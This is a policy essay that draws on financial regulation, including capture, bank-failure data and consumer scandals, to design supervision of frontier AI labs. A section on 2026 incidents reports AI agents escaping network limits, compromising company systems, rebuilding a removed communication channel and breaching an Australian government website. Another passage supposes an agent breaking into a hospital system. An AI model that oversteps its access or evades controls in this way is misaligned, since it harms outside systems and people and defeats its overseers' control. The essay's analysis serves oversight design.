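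*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes to solve the pay problem with a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the labs and overseen by a public agency, that could pay market wages. But every member lab would have a seat on the organisation's board, and lab staff could join the committees that write its audit rules. The paper accepts that capture is a concern and argues that a formal process would be better than today's opaque lobbying. That may be true, but the labs would still have a direct say in what the examiners examine. A public agency exempt from ordinary pay limits could pay examiners more without giving the labs that say.

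External auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because they can benefit from pleasing a lab without changing jobs. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies chooses and pays its own auditor. An audit firm with three of them as clients would lose about a third of this business if one left. Its managers might not ask anyone to soften a report, but they would notice which staff kept clients happy.

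Under some proposals for permanent private oversight, the state would license private organisations, and labs would choose one to certify that they met the state's safety goals. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this and would instead require labs to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a lab's risks would lose its own money, so it has a better incentive than an auditor to judge them correctly. That incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because an insurer that can pay at most $5 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Labs could also shop around for the least demanding insurer.

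A simpler remedy is for the supervisor to appoint the auditor and the lab to pay, as in some skilled-person reviews. The supervisor could still be captured, so it should publish its reasons for each appointment.

Prudential supervision's added risk of capture is probably greater for AI labs than for banks, because supervisors would need long, close contact with a lab's staff and would have to judge its safeguards without an agreed standard. Outsiders would struggle to notice if those supervisors were too lenient. Lenient conduct supervision would be easier to notice, because journalists can often repeat a chatbot conversation themselves.

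### What the safeguards would cost

Wills's full article lists several defences that supervisors in other industries have developed. Each makes capture harder, but most also make supervisors less effective in some other way.

Rotating supervisors to another firm at least every five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its senior officers, means the team loses their knowledge of the firm they leave. If it takes six months to learn how a lab works, a supervisor who moves every five years spends a tenth of their time learning, while one who moves every year spends half. Five years therefore seems reasonable, provided the whole team doesn't leave at once. The rule also has to cover more than the head of the team. At the OCC, the head of each large-bank team had to change banks every five years, but the leader of a smaller group could run credit risk at one bank for ten years and then asset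 management at the same bank for another ten.

**Cooling-off periods.** For a year after leaving the agency, the OCC's most senior examiners can't take pay from a bank they recently oversaw. Most examiners face no such ban. Suppose an AI regulator earns $200,000 a year and a lab offers $1 million a year. Over five years, the move is worth an extra $4 million. A one-year ban cuts that to $3.2 million, which is still very tempting, and a three-year ban to $1.6 million.

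But a long ban would put off many of the people a supervisor most needs. Bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated tend to leave soonest. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on job moves could make this worse. The government could make the ban less of a deterrent by paying people while it lasts. If four officials left each year under a three-year ban, the government would be paying 12 at any time. At their old salaries, that would come to $2.4 million a year, a small expense compared with losing good candidates. The ban should cover every frontier lab, since an official might otherwise favour one lab and then join its rival.

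In a horizontal review, one team asks the same question at every lab, so an examiner who has grown too friendly with one lab can't quietly apply a lower standard there. The team can also see when a safeguard that one lab calls impossible is routine at another. These reviews go into less depth, however, because a question that suits every lab may miss the unusual feature that makes one of them dangerous. Reviewers would also know several competitors' secrets, so a leak would do more damage.

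Supervisors who work from their own offices socialize less with the people they oversee, but they also hear less. The OCC planned to move its teams out of large banks' offices, but its head abandoned the plan in 2017 as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

A lab would find it harder to capture two supervisors than one, but two supervisors can also weaken each other. State and federal supervisors both oversaw American banks in every cycle until some banks moved to alternating examinations. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that didn't switch. After the switch, ratings became more generous and banks held slightly less capital, apparently because the stricter supervisor now had control only half the time.

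Overlap between agencies can also delay action. Washington Mutual, a lender with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 after two federal agencies disagreed over how to handle it, and a congressional investigation largely blamed the delay. Firms may also choose the more lenient agency, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it changed its legal status and escaped two regulators that were more critical of it. This should be harder for an AI lab if each agency's powers depend on where the lab's models are used, not where it registers. Two agencies would protect the public best if each could act alone and could not cancel the other's findings.

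In peer review, officials from another team or country can check whether a supervisor's conclusions follow from the evidence. One such review made the OCC reconsider its vision statement. Good reviewers for AI would be scarce, and they would need access to secret material. They might also share the supervisor's assumptions, especially if they had all come from the same few labs. Wills also suggests hiring people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate to argue for the finding that everyone else wants to drop.

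All of these reviewers would need records to review, so a supervisor should keep every draft finding, with the name of anyone who removed or weakened it and the reason. This would take examiners a few minutes per decision and would not reduce their knowledge of the lab. It might make some of them more guarded in what they write, but it would also give an honest examiner who had been overruled evidence to show an inspector general.

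## How well has each model caught harm?

American bank supervisors recognise most failing banks in the year before they close, but are much worse at spotting danger several years ahead. Conduct supervisors have won customers very large sums in compensation, often years after the first warnings. No AI lab has had a supervisor with a comparable record to judge. In the best-known incidents of 2026, OpenAI took weeks or months to understand what its agents had done. In two prominent chatbot cases, families discovered the harm after a child had died.

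A supervisor can fail to notice a problem, notice it and do too little, or act too late to limit the damage. Better examiners may help an agency notice problems, but they won't help much with weak responses if the agency is reluctant to confront firms.

### Banks that were about to fail

Correia and colleagues used confidential records on about 10,000 American banks between 2000 and 2023, around 550 of which failed. Their evidence is unusually good because it includes the banks that survived. The table shows how supervisors rated the failed and surviving banks on the CAMELS scale, where 5 is the worst.

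| CAMELS rating | Banks that survived | Failing banks, last five years | Failing banks, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 90% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

A bank rated 5 had a 30% chance of failing in the next three years, while a bank rated 1 or 2 had almost none. The ratings could identify about three-quarters of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the rest. This still produces many false alarms because only about 29 of every 10,000 banks would fail in a typical year. The ratings would identify about 22 of those 29 and might wrongly flag up to 100 healthy banks. That is acceptable if a false alarm leads to another examination.

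These figures somewhat overstate how well supervisors predict bank failures, because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 fell on a Friday, the day officials prefer to close banks. A rating of 5 is therefore partly a forecast of the supervisors' own actions.

The ratings do much worse over longer periods. In slides presented in 2026, Correia and colleagues report tests of how well the ratings distinguish a bank that will fail in four to five years from one that will not. The ratings ranked the failing bank as riskier about 66% of the time, compared with 74% for a measure based on how fast each bank's lending had grown and 50% for chance. They call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". An AI supervisor should probably track simple growth figures, such as the number of agents a lab runs, rather than rely only on examiners' impressions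 of how well the lab is managed.

Supervisors acted on what they knew. More than 80% of the failed banks had been under some public enforcement action, compared with about 35% of the survivors. But only about a quarter of the failed banks had faced the most drastic measure, prompt corrective action, which can force a bank to raise new capital. The law allows this only once a bank's reported capital is very low, and many banks reached that point just before they failed. A law that let officials suspend a lab's agents only after a proven loss of control would have the same weakness.

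### What stricter examiners achieved

Correia and colleagues tested whether strictness helps by using the alternating schedule of state and federal examiners, since federal examiners tend to be stricter. Banks whose last examination before the 2008 crisis was by the state were due a federal one soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Which examiner a bank got early in the crisis was therefore close to random. They compared about 3,600 banks.

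Banks that were assigned the stricter examiner were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, when the overall failure rate was 3.4%. The most likely explanation is that strict examiners closed insolvent banks that lenient ones allowed to stay open. Among banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about 430 days sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9% of their assets. For a failed bank with $1 billion in assets, that would cut the average loss from about $220 million to $130 million. The saving is less certain than the rise in closures because it is estimated from only 116 failures.

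Part of the saving came from dividends, which stricter supervision reduced by an amount equal to 1.4% of the banks' assets before the crisis. Faster closure might explain up to a third of the saving. Early strictness also had lasting effects, because a bank that got a tough first examination was more likely to join the list of troubled banks, and overstretched supervisors then gave it more of their attention for years.

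However, stricter supervision also reduced total lending by 5.8% up to the end of 2013. Some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay. But business lending fell too, even though business loans had defaulted less often than property loans. By the end of 2018 the difference in lending had almost disappeared. Correia and colleagues don't claim to know whether supervisors were too strict or too lenient overall.

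Their results apply to state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, where most failures came from bad loans. Bad loans build up over years and leave evidence in the accounts. A lab's safeguards could fail in an afternoon, with no earlier decline for examiners to track. The trade-off probably applies to labs too, since a supervisor strict enough to stop dangerous models early would also delay some safe ones.

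### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a satisfactory CAMELS rating of 2 before it failed in March 2023. Its failure is the clearest recent case of prudential supervisors missing a danger. The Federal Reserve published many of the documents, and Tarullo uses them to reconstruct what supervisors knew.

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, mainly by serving start-ups and technology companies. 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It had also dropped its hedges against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

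SVB still met its capital requirements, because the rules let a bank of its size leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of $15 billion, but the figure would have been about minus $3 billion if its assets had been valued at market prices.

Supervisors concentrated on SVB's process for managing liquidity and paid little attention to how much cash it could raise. They seem to have been reassured that the US government backed the bonds SVB held, but this backing protected the bank against default, not against a fall in price. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required cash buffer, and supervisors may have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational". When SVB's own models gave alarming results, the bank changed their assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet supervisors did not respond quickly or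 firmly.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Officials were much better at limiting the damage than at foreseeing it. They kept the crisis short by guaranteeing the uninsured deposits and offering other banks cheap loans, although First Republic, a larger bank, failed some weeks later.

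Supervisors had access to SVB's finances, and even outside analysts knew about the bond losses from its public accounts. But the supervisors did not understand how falling bond prices and nervous depositors could combine. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake by confirming that a lab has a committee to review its agents' permissions without finding out what the agents can do.

Supervisors should examine process as well as financial risk. US agencies now direct examiners towards material financial risks. Tarullo accepts that examiners have sometimes been fussy about procedure, but he calls a focus on material financial risks alone "badly misguided". SVB's vacant risk officer post was a fault of process, and it was visible long before the losses reached the bank's reported capital.

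### Why such lapses may recur

Tarullo argues that supervisors will keep missing dangers like this even under leaders who want them to be tough. Part of the reason is that in good times, borrowers want credit and almost nobody campaigns for stricter supervision. In January 2006, the US agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing that September. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

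Supervisors also hear much more about being too harsh than about being too lenient. A bank that resents a finding can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress. If examiners overlook a flaw in the bank's risk model, nobody may know until a recession exposes it.

Tarullo's most original argument is that the more conscientiously an agency's leaders direct its examiners, the less likely the examiners are to find a danger nobody has thought of. Finding such dangers is a large part of a supervisor's job. Leaders cannot watch every examiner, so they issue a list of priorities. Examiners learn that working through the list is safe for their careers, while time spent on an unlisted worry could earn them a reprimand. Each new priority leaves them less time for anything else. Working from a list can also lead examiners to burden banks with demands about trivial matters on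 it.

There is less evidence for this than for the findings on failing banks. It comes from a few failures and from Tarullo's own conversations with supervisors, which he describes as unscientific. He also warns that post-mortems make reasonable decisions look foolish, and that no reports are written on the banks that supervisors saved. But three of the 30 largest American banks failed within weeks of each other, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

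The checklist problem would probably be worse at an AI lab, because banks have failed in familiar ways for centuries, while the list of ways to lose control of a model is new. Examiners with a list of tests for biological and cyber risks might never ask whether agents in separate experiments could communicate. A supervisor could reduce the problem by reserving part of each examination for questions the examiners choose themselves.

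### Three scandals in consumer finance

Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened millions of accounts and sold other products without customers' proper consent, because managers set sales targets that employees could not meet honestly. The bank later admitted that this went on from 2002 to 2016. The public learned about it from the *Los Angeles Times* in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the city, the CFPB and the OCC.

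The OCC had enough information to investigate much earlier. Its 2017 review found that its examiners knew in January 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge, but the review found no evidence that they looked into the cause. The OCC kept a full-time team at Wells Fargo, so a lack of access or frequent contact doesn't explain the failure.

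Customers had paid small fees on these accounts. By the 2016 settlement, the bank had identified about $2.6 million to refund, or roughly $25 for each account that had incurred a fee. A later class action produced a $142 million fund, which also covered harm such as damaged credit scores. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, so most of the money it paid was punishment rather than redress.

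British banks sold payment protection insurance alongside loans and credit cards, to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many buyers could never have claimed, for example because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought a policy. Firms sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010.

The charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint to the competition authorities in September 2005. The FSA had begun regulating these sales that January and published its own critical review in November, so it noticed the problem within a year. It then fined individual firms and wrote to the industry, but did not publish detailed rules for handling past sales until August 2010. The banks challenged the rules in court and lost in April 2011, more than five years after the first review.

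Firms eventually paid about £38 billion to people who complained between 2011 and the end of the scheme, the largest redress in British financial history. The National Audit Office estimated in 2016 that claims companies, which complained on customers' behalf for a share of the payout, had by then taken between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of this. Requiring firms themselves to find and pay the victims would have avoided most of that cost.

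**Australia's royal commission.** In December 2017 the Australian government set up a public inquiry into misconduct in banking, pensions and financial services under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge. It reported in February 2019. One of its main subjects was "fees for no service", in which firms charged customers for regular financial advice they never gave. A few firms kept charging customers who had died.

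The conduct regulator, ASIC, had already found this. It began a project on the fees in 2015, and its October 2016 report covered charges going back to about 2008. Journalists and whistleblowers had exposed related abuses in financial advice earlier still. But Hayne found that ASIC usually responded to misconduct by negotiating with the firm and rarely went to court. The inquiry also heard that AMP, a large wealth manager, had made about 20 misleading statements to ASIC about its fees.

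In 2016 ASIC expected compensation for these fees to total about A$178 million. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered A$4.7 billion for the fees and for poor advice. The two figures don't cover exactly the same harm, but the difference suggests how much officials can underestimate a problem when they depend on the firms to measure it.

In all three cases, officials had good evidence years before most customers received anything. The harms were common, so a modest sample of files would have revealed them. Conduct supervisors were weakest at acting on their evidence, whereas SVB's supervisors did not understand the danger. An AI supervisor with excellent examiners could still repeat the conduct regulators' mistake if its leaders preferred to settle everything by agreement.

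### Who finds wrongdoing, and who never hears of it

Supervisors' modest part in exposing these scandals fits a wider pattern. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that management did not reveal, employees were the first to expose 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

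Rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. An employee who reports fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and this rule applies to much of the healthcare industry. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Most of the frauds concerned misleading accounts, not dangerous products, so the percentages may not apply to AI labs, but the reasons behind them probably do. Employees know the most but risk their careers by speaking, and an external auditor risks losing a client. This supports protecting and perhaps paying whistleblowers at labs. Supervisors should also give examiners time to follow up what employees tell them, because 700 complaints at Wells Fargo did not prompt enough action.

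Scandals are a biased sample of what supervisors do. If examiners persuade a bank to drop a misleading sales script within a month of introducing it, no newspaper reports it and no customer needs compensation. The sample also omits harms that nobody finds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

It is unfair to compare the prudential record on 550 failed banks with three conduct disasters. Bank failures are public, so researchers can count them all and work out how many the supervisors foresaw, but nobody has a list of every mistreated customer. The fairest evidence on conduct supervision is still the study of investment advisers, in which complaints rose at firms that moved to regulators with fewer resources. Judging prudential supervision by SVB alone would be just as misleading, since only 7% of failing banks had ratings as good as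 SVB's in their last year.

### OpenAI's agents

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past limits on their network access and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account of the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI removed the agents' means of communication, the agents created a replacement within days of the tests restarting.

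This incident resembles SVB more than Wells Fargo, because the people in charge had seen part of the evidence and misjudged it. A prudential team that followed OpenAI all year might have asked in May why the traffic remained unexplained, and made the lab find out before it ran more tests. That could have saved up to two months. The examiners' advantage would have been their freedom from deadlines, since the engineers knew the systems better than any official would. A yearly examination would probably have missed the incident, and conduct examiners reviewing customers' conversations would have had no reason to look at internal tests.

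The Australian breach is easier to follow because parliament published almost 100 pages of messages about it. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The dates below are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

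| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |
| OpenAI publishes an apology | 28 September | 101 |

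OpenAI discovered the breach itself, in a review that covered billions of agent runs. The agency had not noticed it. For the first 54 of the 83 days that passed before the email, OpenAI had no record of the breach. Regular reports to a supervisor would not have helped during that time, because OpenAI could not report a breach it didn't know about. A random sample of files would not have helped either, because there were so many runs. A yearly examination starting on a random date would have had only about a 15% chance of beginning within those 54 days.

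Prudential examiners could have done more before the breach than after it. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Examiners could have asked for a list of agents without those safeguards and tested whether any could reach outside systems. This would have revealed the danger without anyone needing to find the one bad run.

The other 29 days passed between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email, which went to an address meant for tips from the public. Conduct supervision would help here, because conduct supervisors check whether and how quickly a firm tells the people it has harmed. A duty to notify victims within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward to about 15 August. New York's 72-hour rule would probably not have applied even if it had been in force, because the breach injured nobody. Australia's government was also slow. Its own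 AI Safety Institute heard about the email only after nine days, a delay that a single supervisor in direct contact with each lab should avoid.

OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), but no outside examiner has a duty to check that they work.

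OpenAI published six more incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated critical and had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These disclosures are to OpenAI's credit, but they create the same bias as the banking scandals, because a lab that searched less thoroughly or published less would appear to have a better record.

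### Chatbots and the families who sued

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI's companion chatbots for about ten months. His mother sued that October, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for several months. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said ChatGPT urged him many times to seek help.

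According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company's systems had detected warning signs before he died. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

A conduct examination could plausibly have found that weakness before the lawsuit, since test accounts that kept up long conversations would probably have revealed it. Judging by OpenAI's later figures, a small sample could be enough. In October 2025 it reported that an earlier version of GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 77% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. At that rate, examiners who read 12 such conversations would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were hard, so examiners would need to read more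 if they sampled from ordinary use. A prudential examination aimed at catastrophic risks would probably not have covered such conversations.

Finding the weakness might not have saved either boy. An examination might have come too late, and the lab might have taken months to fix the fault. Officials reading a sample would also probably have missed any particular teenager. But they could have asked for the accounts with the most self-harm flags and checked what the company had done about each. If the complaint is right about the 377 messages, the company's software had already flagged the danger, and the examiners' most useful question would have been why nobody acted on it.

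## Should one body do both jobs for AI labs, or two?

The record of financial regulators shows how each arrangement tends to fail, but it doesn't prove that one supervisor works better than two. A single regulator is likely to neglect one of its jobs, while two regulators may not tell each other what they know. Governments could also supervise only a lab's control over its models and leave its treatment of users to existing agencies, or rely on private bodies.

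### Three public arrangements

The best argument for a single supervisor is that a lab's dangers don't divide neatly between conduct and prudential supervision. The same managers and engineers may be responsible for a chatbot that fails teenagers and an agent that escapes its test environment. An examiner who learned that managers had postponed one repair to protect revenue would have good reason to check whether they had postponed others. With two agencies, the examiner might have to pass that suspicion to the other agency. People who can test a frontier model are also scarce. If a government could hire only 40 of them to oversee five labs, splitting them evenly between two agencies would leave each agency with four people per lab.

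Two supervisors would each have one goal, so neither could excuse failing at it by pointing to success at another. They could also cover different companies. Britain's FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms, but when the system began in 2013, only about 2,000 were due to have a separate prudential regulator as well, according to Godwin and Schmulow. Similarly, an AI conduct supervisor could cover every popular chatbot, while a prudential supervisor concentrated on the few frontier labs.

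Two supervisors could share one set of experts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) considers whether Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests models, should become the country's AI regulator. Some people favour this, while others fear it would make labs less willing to work with the institute. The paper suggests keeping the institute separate, as a source of expertise for an independent regulator. Such an institute could lend testers to two supervisors as easily as to one, which would largely answer the objection that skilled staff are too scarce for two.

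A government could instead create a prudential-style supervisor for labs and leave conduct to consumer, privacy and sector regulators. Those regulators already exist, and a medicines regulator is better able than a new AI agency to judge a chatbot's advice on drug doses. Three bills before the US Congress come close to this arrangement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

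The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside labs to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as a floor that states can build on. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would start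 almost immediately.

### Contracts and licensed private bodies

Private oversight could begin sooner, because a lab can sign a contract before any legislature acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab give an independent team the same access as an employee. All participating labs would pay into a common fund for these teams, so no lab would pay its own examiners. A team could take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

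The contract would also let the team stop three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The team would therefore have the access and discretion of a supervisor, though its members would not be public officials.

Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, did something similar. It examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because the members settled payments with each other every day. AI labs don't depend on each other in that way.

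Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, acknowledge that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a lab facing a stop on years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write a law. The stops would take effect only after a set number of labs had signed, so that no lab would fall behind by stopping alone. Even a supervisor with the power to stop a firm may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

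In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", which would give the state a larger role. As Mehta describes it, governments would license private regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and audit them. The regulators would compete to oversee labs. Competition could reward better ways of testing models, but labs could also seek out lenient regulators, so the system would depend on the government's audits. To discover that a private regulator had missed a dangerous agent, the government's auditors would need much the same skills and access as a public supervisor.

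Mehta thinks regulatory markets are compatible with a public coordinator, which could combine reports from several private regulators and look for risks that spread between labs. The coordinator would be important because a private regulator with two labs as clients would not see a weakness common to all five labs.

### What happened in Britain, America and Australia

Britain's single regulator, the FSA, could see both a bank's finances and its treatment of customers, but still missed the danger at Northern Rock. Godwin and Schmulow conclude that one agency cannot enforce both kinds of regulation, but the official reviews also found other causes. In his 2009 review, Adair Turner found a bias towards conduct, but also blamed a belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that supervisors should leave strategy to a bank's managers. In its 2011 report on the near-collapse of the Royal Bank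 of Scotland, the FSA added that it had put too few staff on the largest banks. A separate prudential regulator with the same beliefs and the same number of staff might have missed the danger too. Even with the FSA's attention to conduct, customers waited years for redress over payment protection insurance.

American bank regulators neglected conduct supervision. In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending. The Fed made limited rule changes in 2001, which ended up covering only about 1% of subprime loans, and did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, called the Fed's failure to stop these loans "pivotal".

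Agencies with both jobs have differed in which one they favoured. The FSA, which the British government created after a consumer scandal, favoured conduct. The American agencies, which existed mainly to keep banks sound, favoured soundness. An integrated AI supervisor might likewise neglect whichever job seemed less urgent when legislators created it. After the incidents of 2026, the neglected job would probably be conduct.

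Separating the jobs does not guarantee that either will be done well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, but Wells Fargo employees kept opening accounts without customers' consent for about five more years.

For two decades, Australia's prudential and conduct authorities coordinated largely by informal agreement. They had written understandings about sharing information and met in a council with the central bank and the Treasury. In 2019, Kenneth Hayne's royal commission recommended that Australia keep both authorities. But informal cooperation had evidently not been enough, and the commission also recommended a law requiring them to cooperate, share information as far as practicable and tell each other about suspected breaches in the other's area. Parliament passed such a law in 2020.

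From the start, British law has required the two authorities to coordinate. They must review their written agreement at least once a year, and it goes before Parliament. The Treasury can decide which of them leads on a subject. Godwin and Schmulow warn that formal duties can encourage box-ticking, and suspect that the regulators' culture matters more than the mechanism for coordination. They may be right, but legislators can write a duty to share information much more easily than they can create a cooperative culture.

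None of these reviews can isolate the effect of regulatory structure. Each covered one country after something had gone wrong, with no differently organised regulator of the same firms for comparison. Structural reforms also coincided with other changes. Britain tightened its capital rules and changed its supervisors' approach in the same years that it broke up the FSA. The American law that created the consumer bureau also set new mortgage standards and brought many nonbank lenders under federal supervision.

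The United States might offer a better test, because banks with more than $10 billion in assets have a separate consumer supervisor and smaller ones do not. Researchers could compare how banks just above and just below that threshold treat their customers. Even then, any difference might come from the supervisor's staff or leaders rather than its independence.

### Three cases

The table shows, for each arrangement, who would probably notice a problem and who could act on it. It assumes each public supervisor has full access to the labs and can order changes.

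| Arrangement | A companion chatbot harms minors | An agent breaches an outside system | A privacy promise limits safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated supervisor | It sees complaints and internal records, and can order repairs | It sees the agent's logs, and can suspend the agent and make the lab tell the victim | It sees both sides and decides between them |
| Two specialised supervisors | The conduct supervisor sees the harm and can order repairs | The prudential supervisor can suspend the agent; the conduct supervisor can make the lab tell the victim | Each sees one side, and the law must state whose order prevails |
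| Prudential supervisor, with conduct left to other agencies | Consumer agencies see mainly complaints and act case by case | The supervisor can suspend the agent; other agencies may hear of the breach late | The supervisor and a privacy regulator may give conflicting orders |
| Contract or licensed private body | Possibly nobody, unless the terms cover it | A team inside the lab can stop the agent, if the lab has signed | The private body cannot set aside privacy law |

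Jurisdiction is the main difficulty with companion chatbots, because many come from companies that don't build frontier models. Character.AI, whose chatbots Sewell Setzer used, would almost certainly have fallen below the $500 million revenue threshold in New York's law. An integrated supervisor that covered only frontier labs would have had no authority over it. A conduct supervisor could cover any company whose chatbot attracts many young users.

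If legislators left this case to existing American agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have the broadest role. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. Such orders let the FTC obtain non-public information, but it does not examine labs regularly or keep a team that knows their systems.

The private options are a poor fit. None of the stops that Rosenbacke and colleagues list concerns how a chatbot treats a child. A licensed regulator could cover this if the government set a target for it, but some versions would weaken the families' main remedy, which is to sue. The Dispatch describes SB 813, a 2025 California bill that offered to shield developers from lawsuits over harmful use of their systems if they met a licensed private body's standards. Under such a bill, a family might be unable to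 sue even if the private body had never tested long conversations.

The goals of conduct and prudential supervision hardly conflict in this case, but pursuing both can require the same staff. If one supervisor gives the lab two weeks to repair the chatbot and another gives it two weeks to close a security hole, the same engineers may have to do both. An integrated supervisor could decide which repair comes first, while two supervisors would have to agree on the order or leave the choice to the lab.

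Suppose a lab's AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system while researching waiting times. The hospital is not the lab's customer and doesn't know about the breach. A prudential supervisor with access to the logs is the official most likely to find out, and could suspend the agent the same day. If there are two supervisors, each might assume the other has made the lab call the hospital. The law could prevent this by giving one of them the lead.

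The two jobs also conflict over publicity. If hundreds of other hospitals use the same software, announcing the breach would show criminals how to get in. A prudential supervisor would want to keep the breach secret until the hospitals had fixed the flaw, while a conduct supervisor would want patients to know that someone had seen their records. The lab could tell the affected hospital at once and publish the details later, but officials would still have to decide how long patients should wait.

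Contract-based supervision works best in this case, because Rosenbacke and colleagues' list of stops includes letting agents out of a test environment. The contract would also have to cover agents that the lab had already allowed online, and the team would be there only if the lab had signed it.

A lab might promise business customers that it will delete their conversations immediately. Its security staff might then discover that criminals are splitting cyberattacks into harmless-looking tasks across dozens of accounts, which the staff can detect only by comparing several weeks of conversations. A prudential supervisor would want the lab to keep records for 30 days, while a conduct supervisor would want it to delete the conversations immediately, as promised.

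Technical compromises reduce this conflict but don't remove it. If customers hold 10 million conversations a day, a lab that keeps everything for 30 days stores 300 million. If software scanned each conversation and kept only the 0.1% that looked suspicious, the lab would store 300,000. But it would lose most of the harmless-looking pieces, which the staff need to compare. Someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for better detection.

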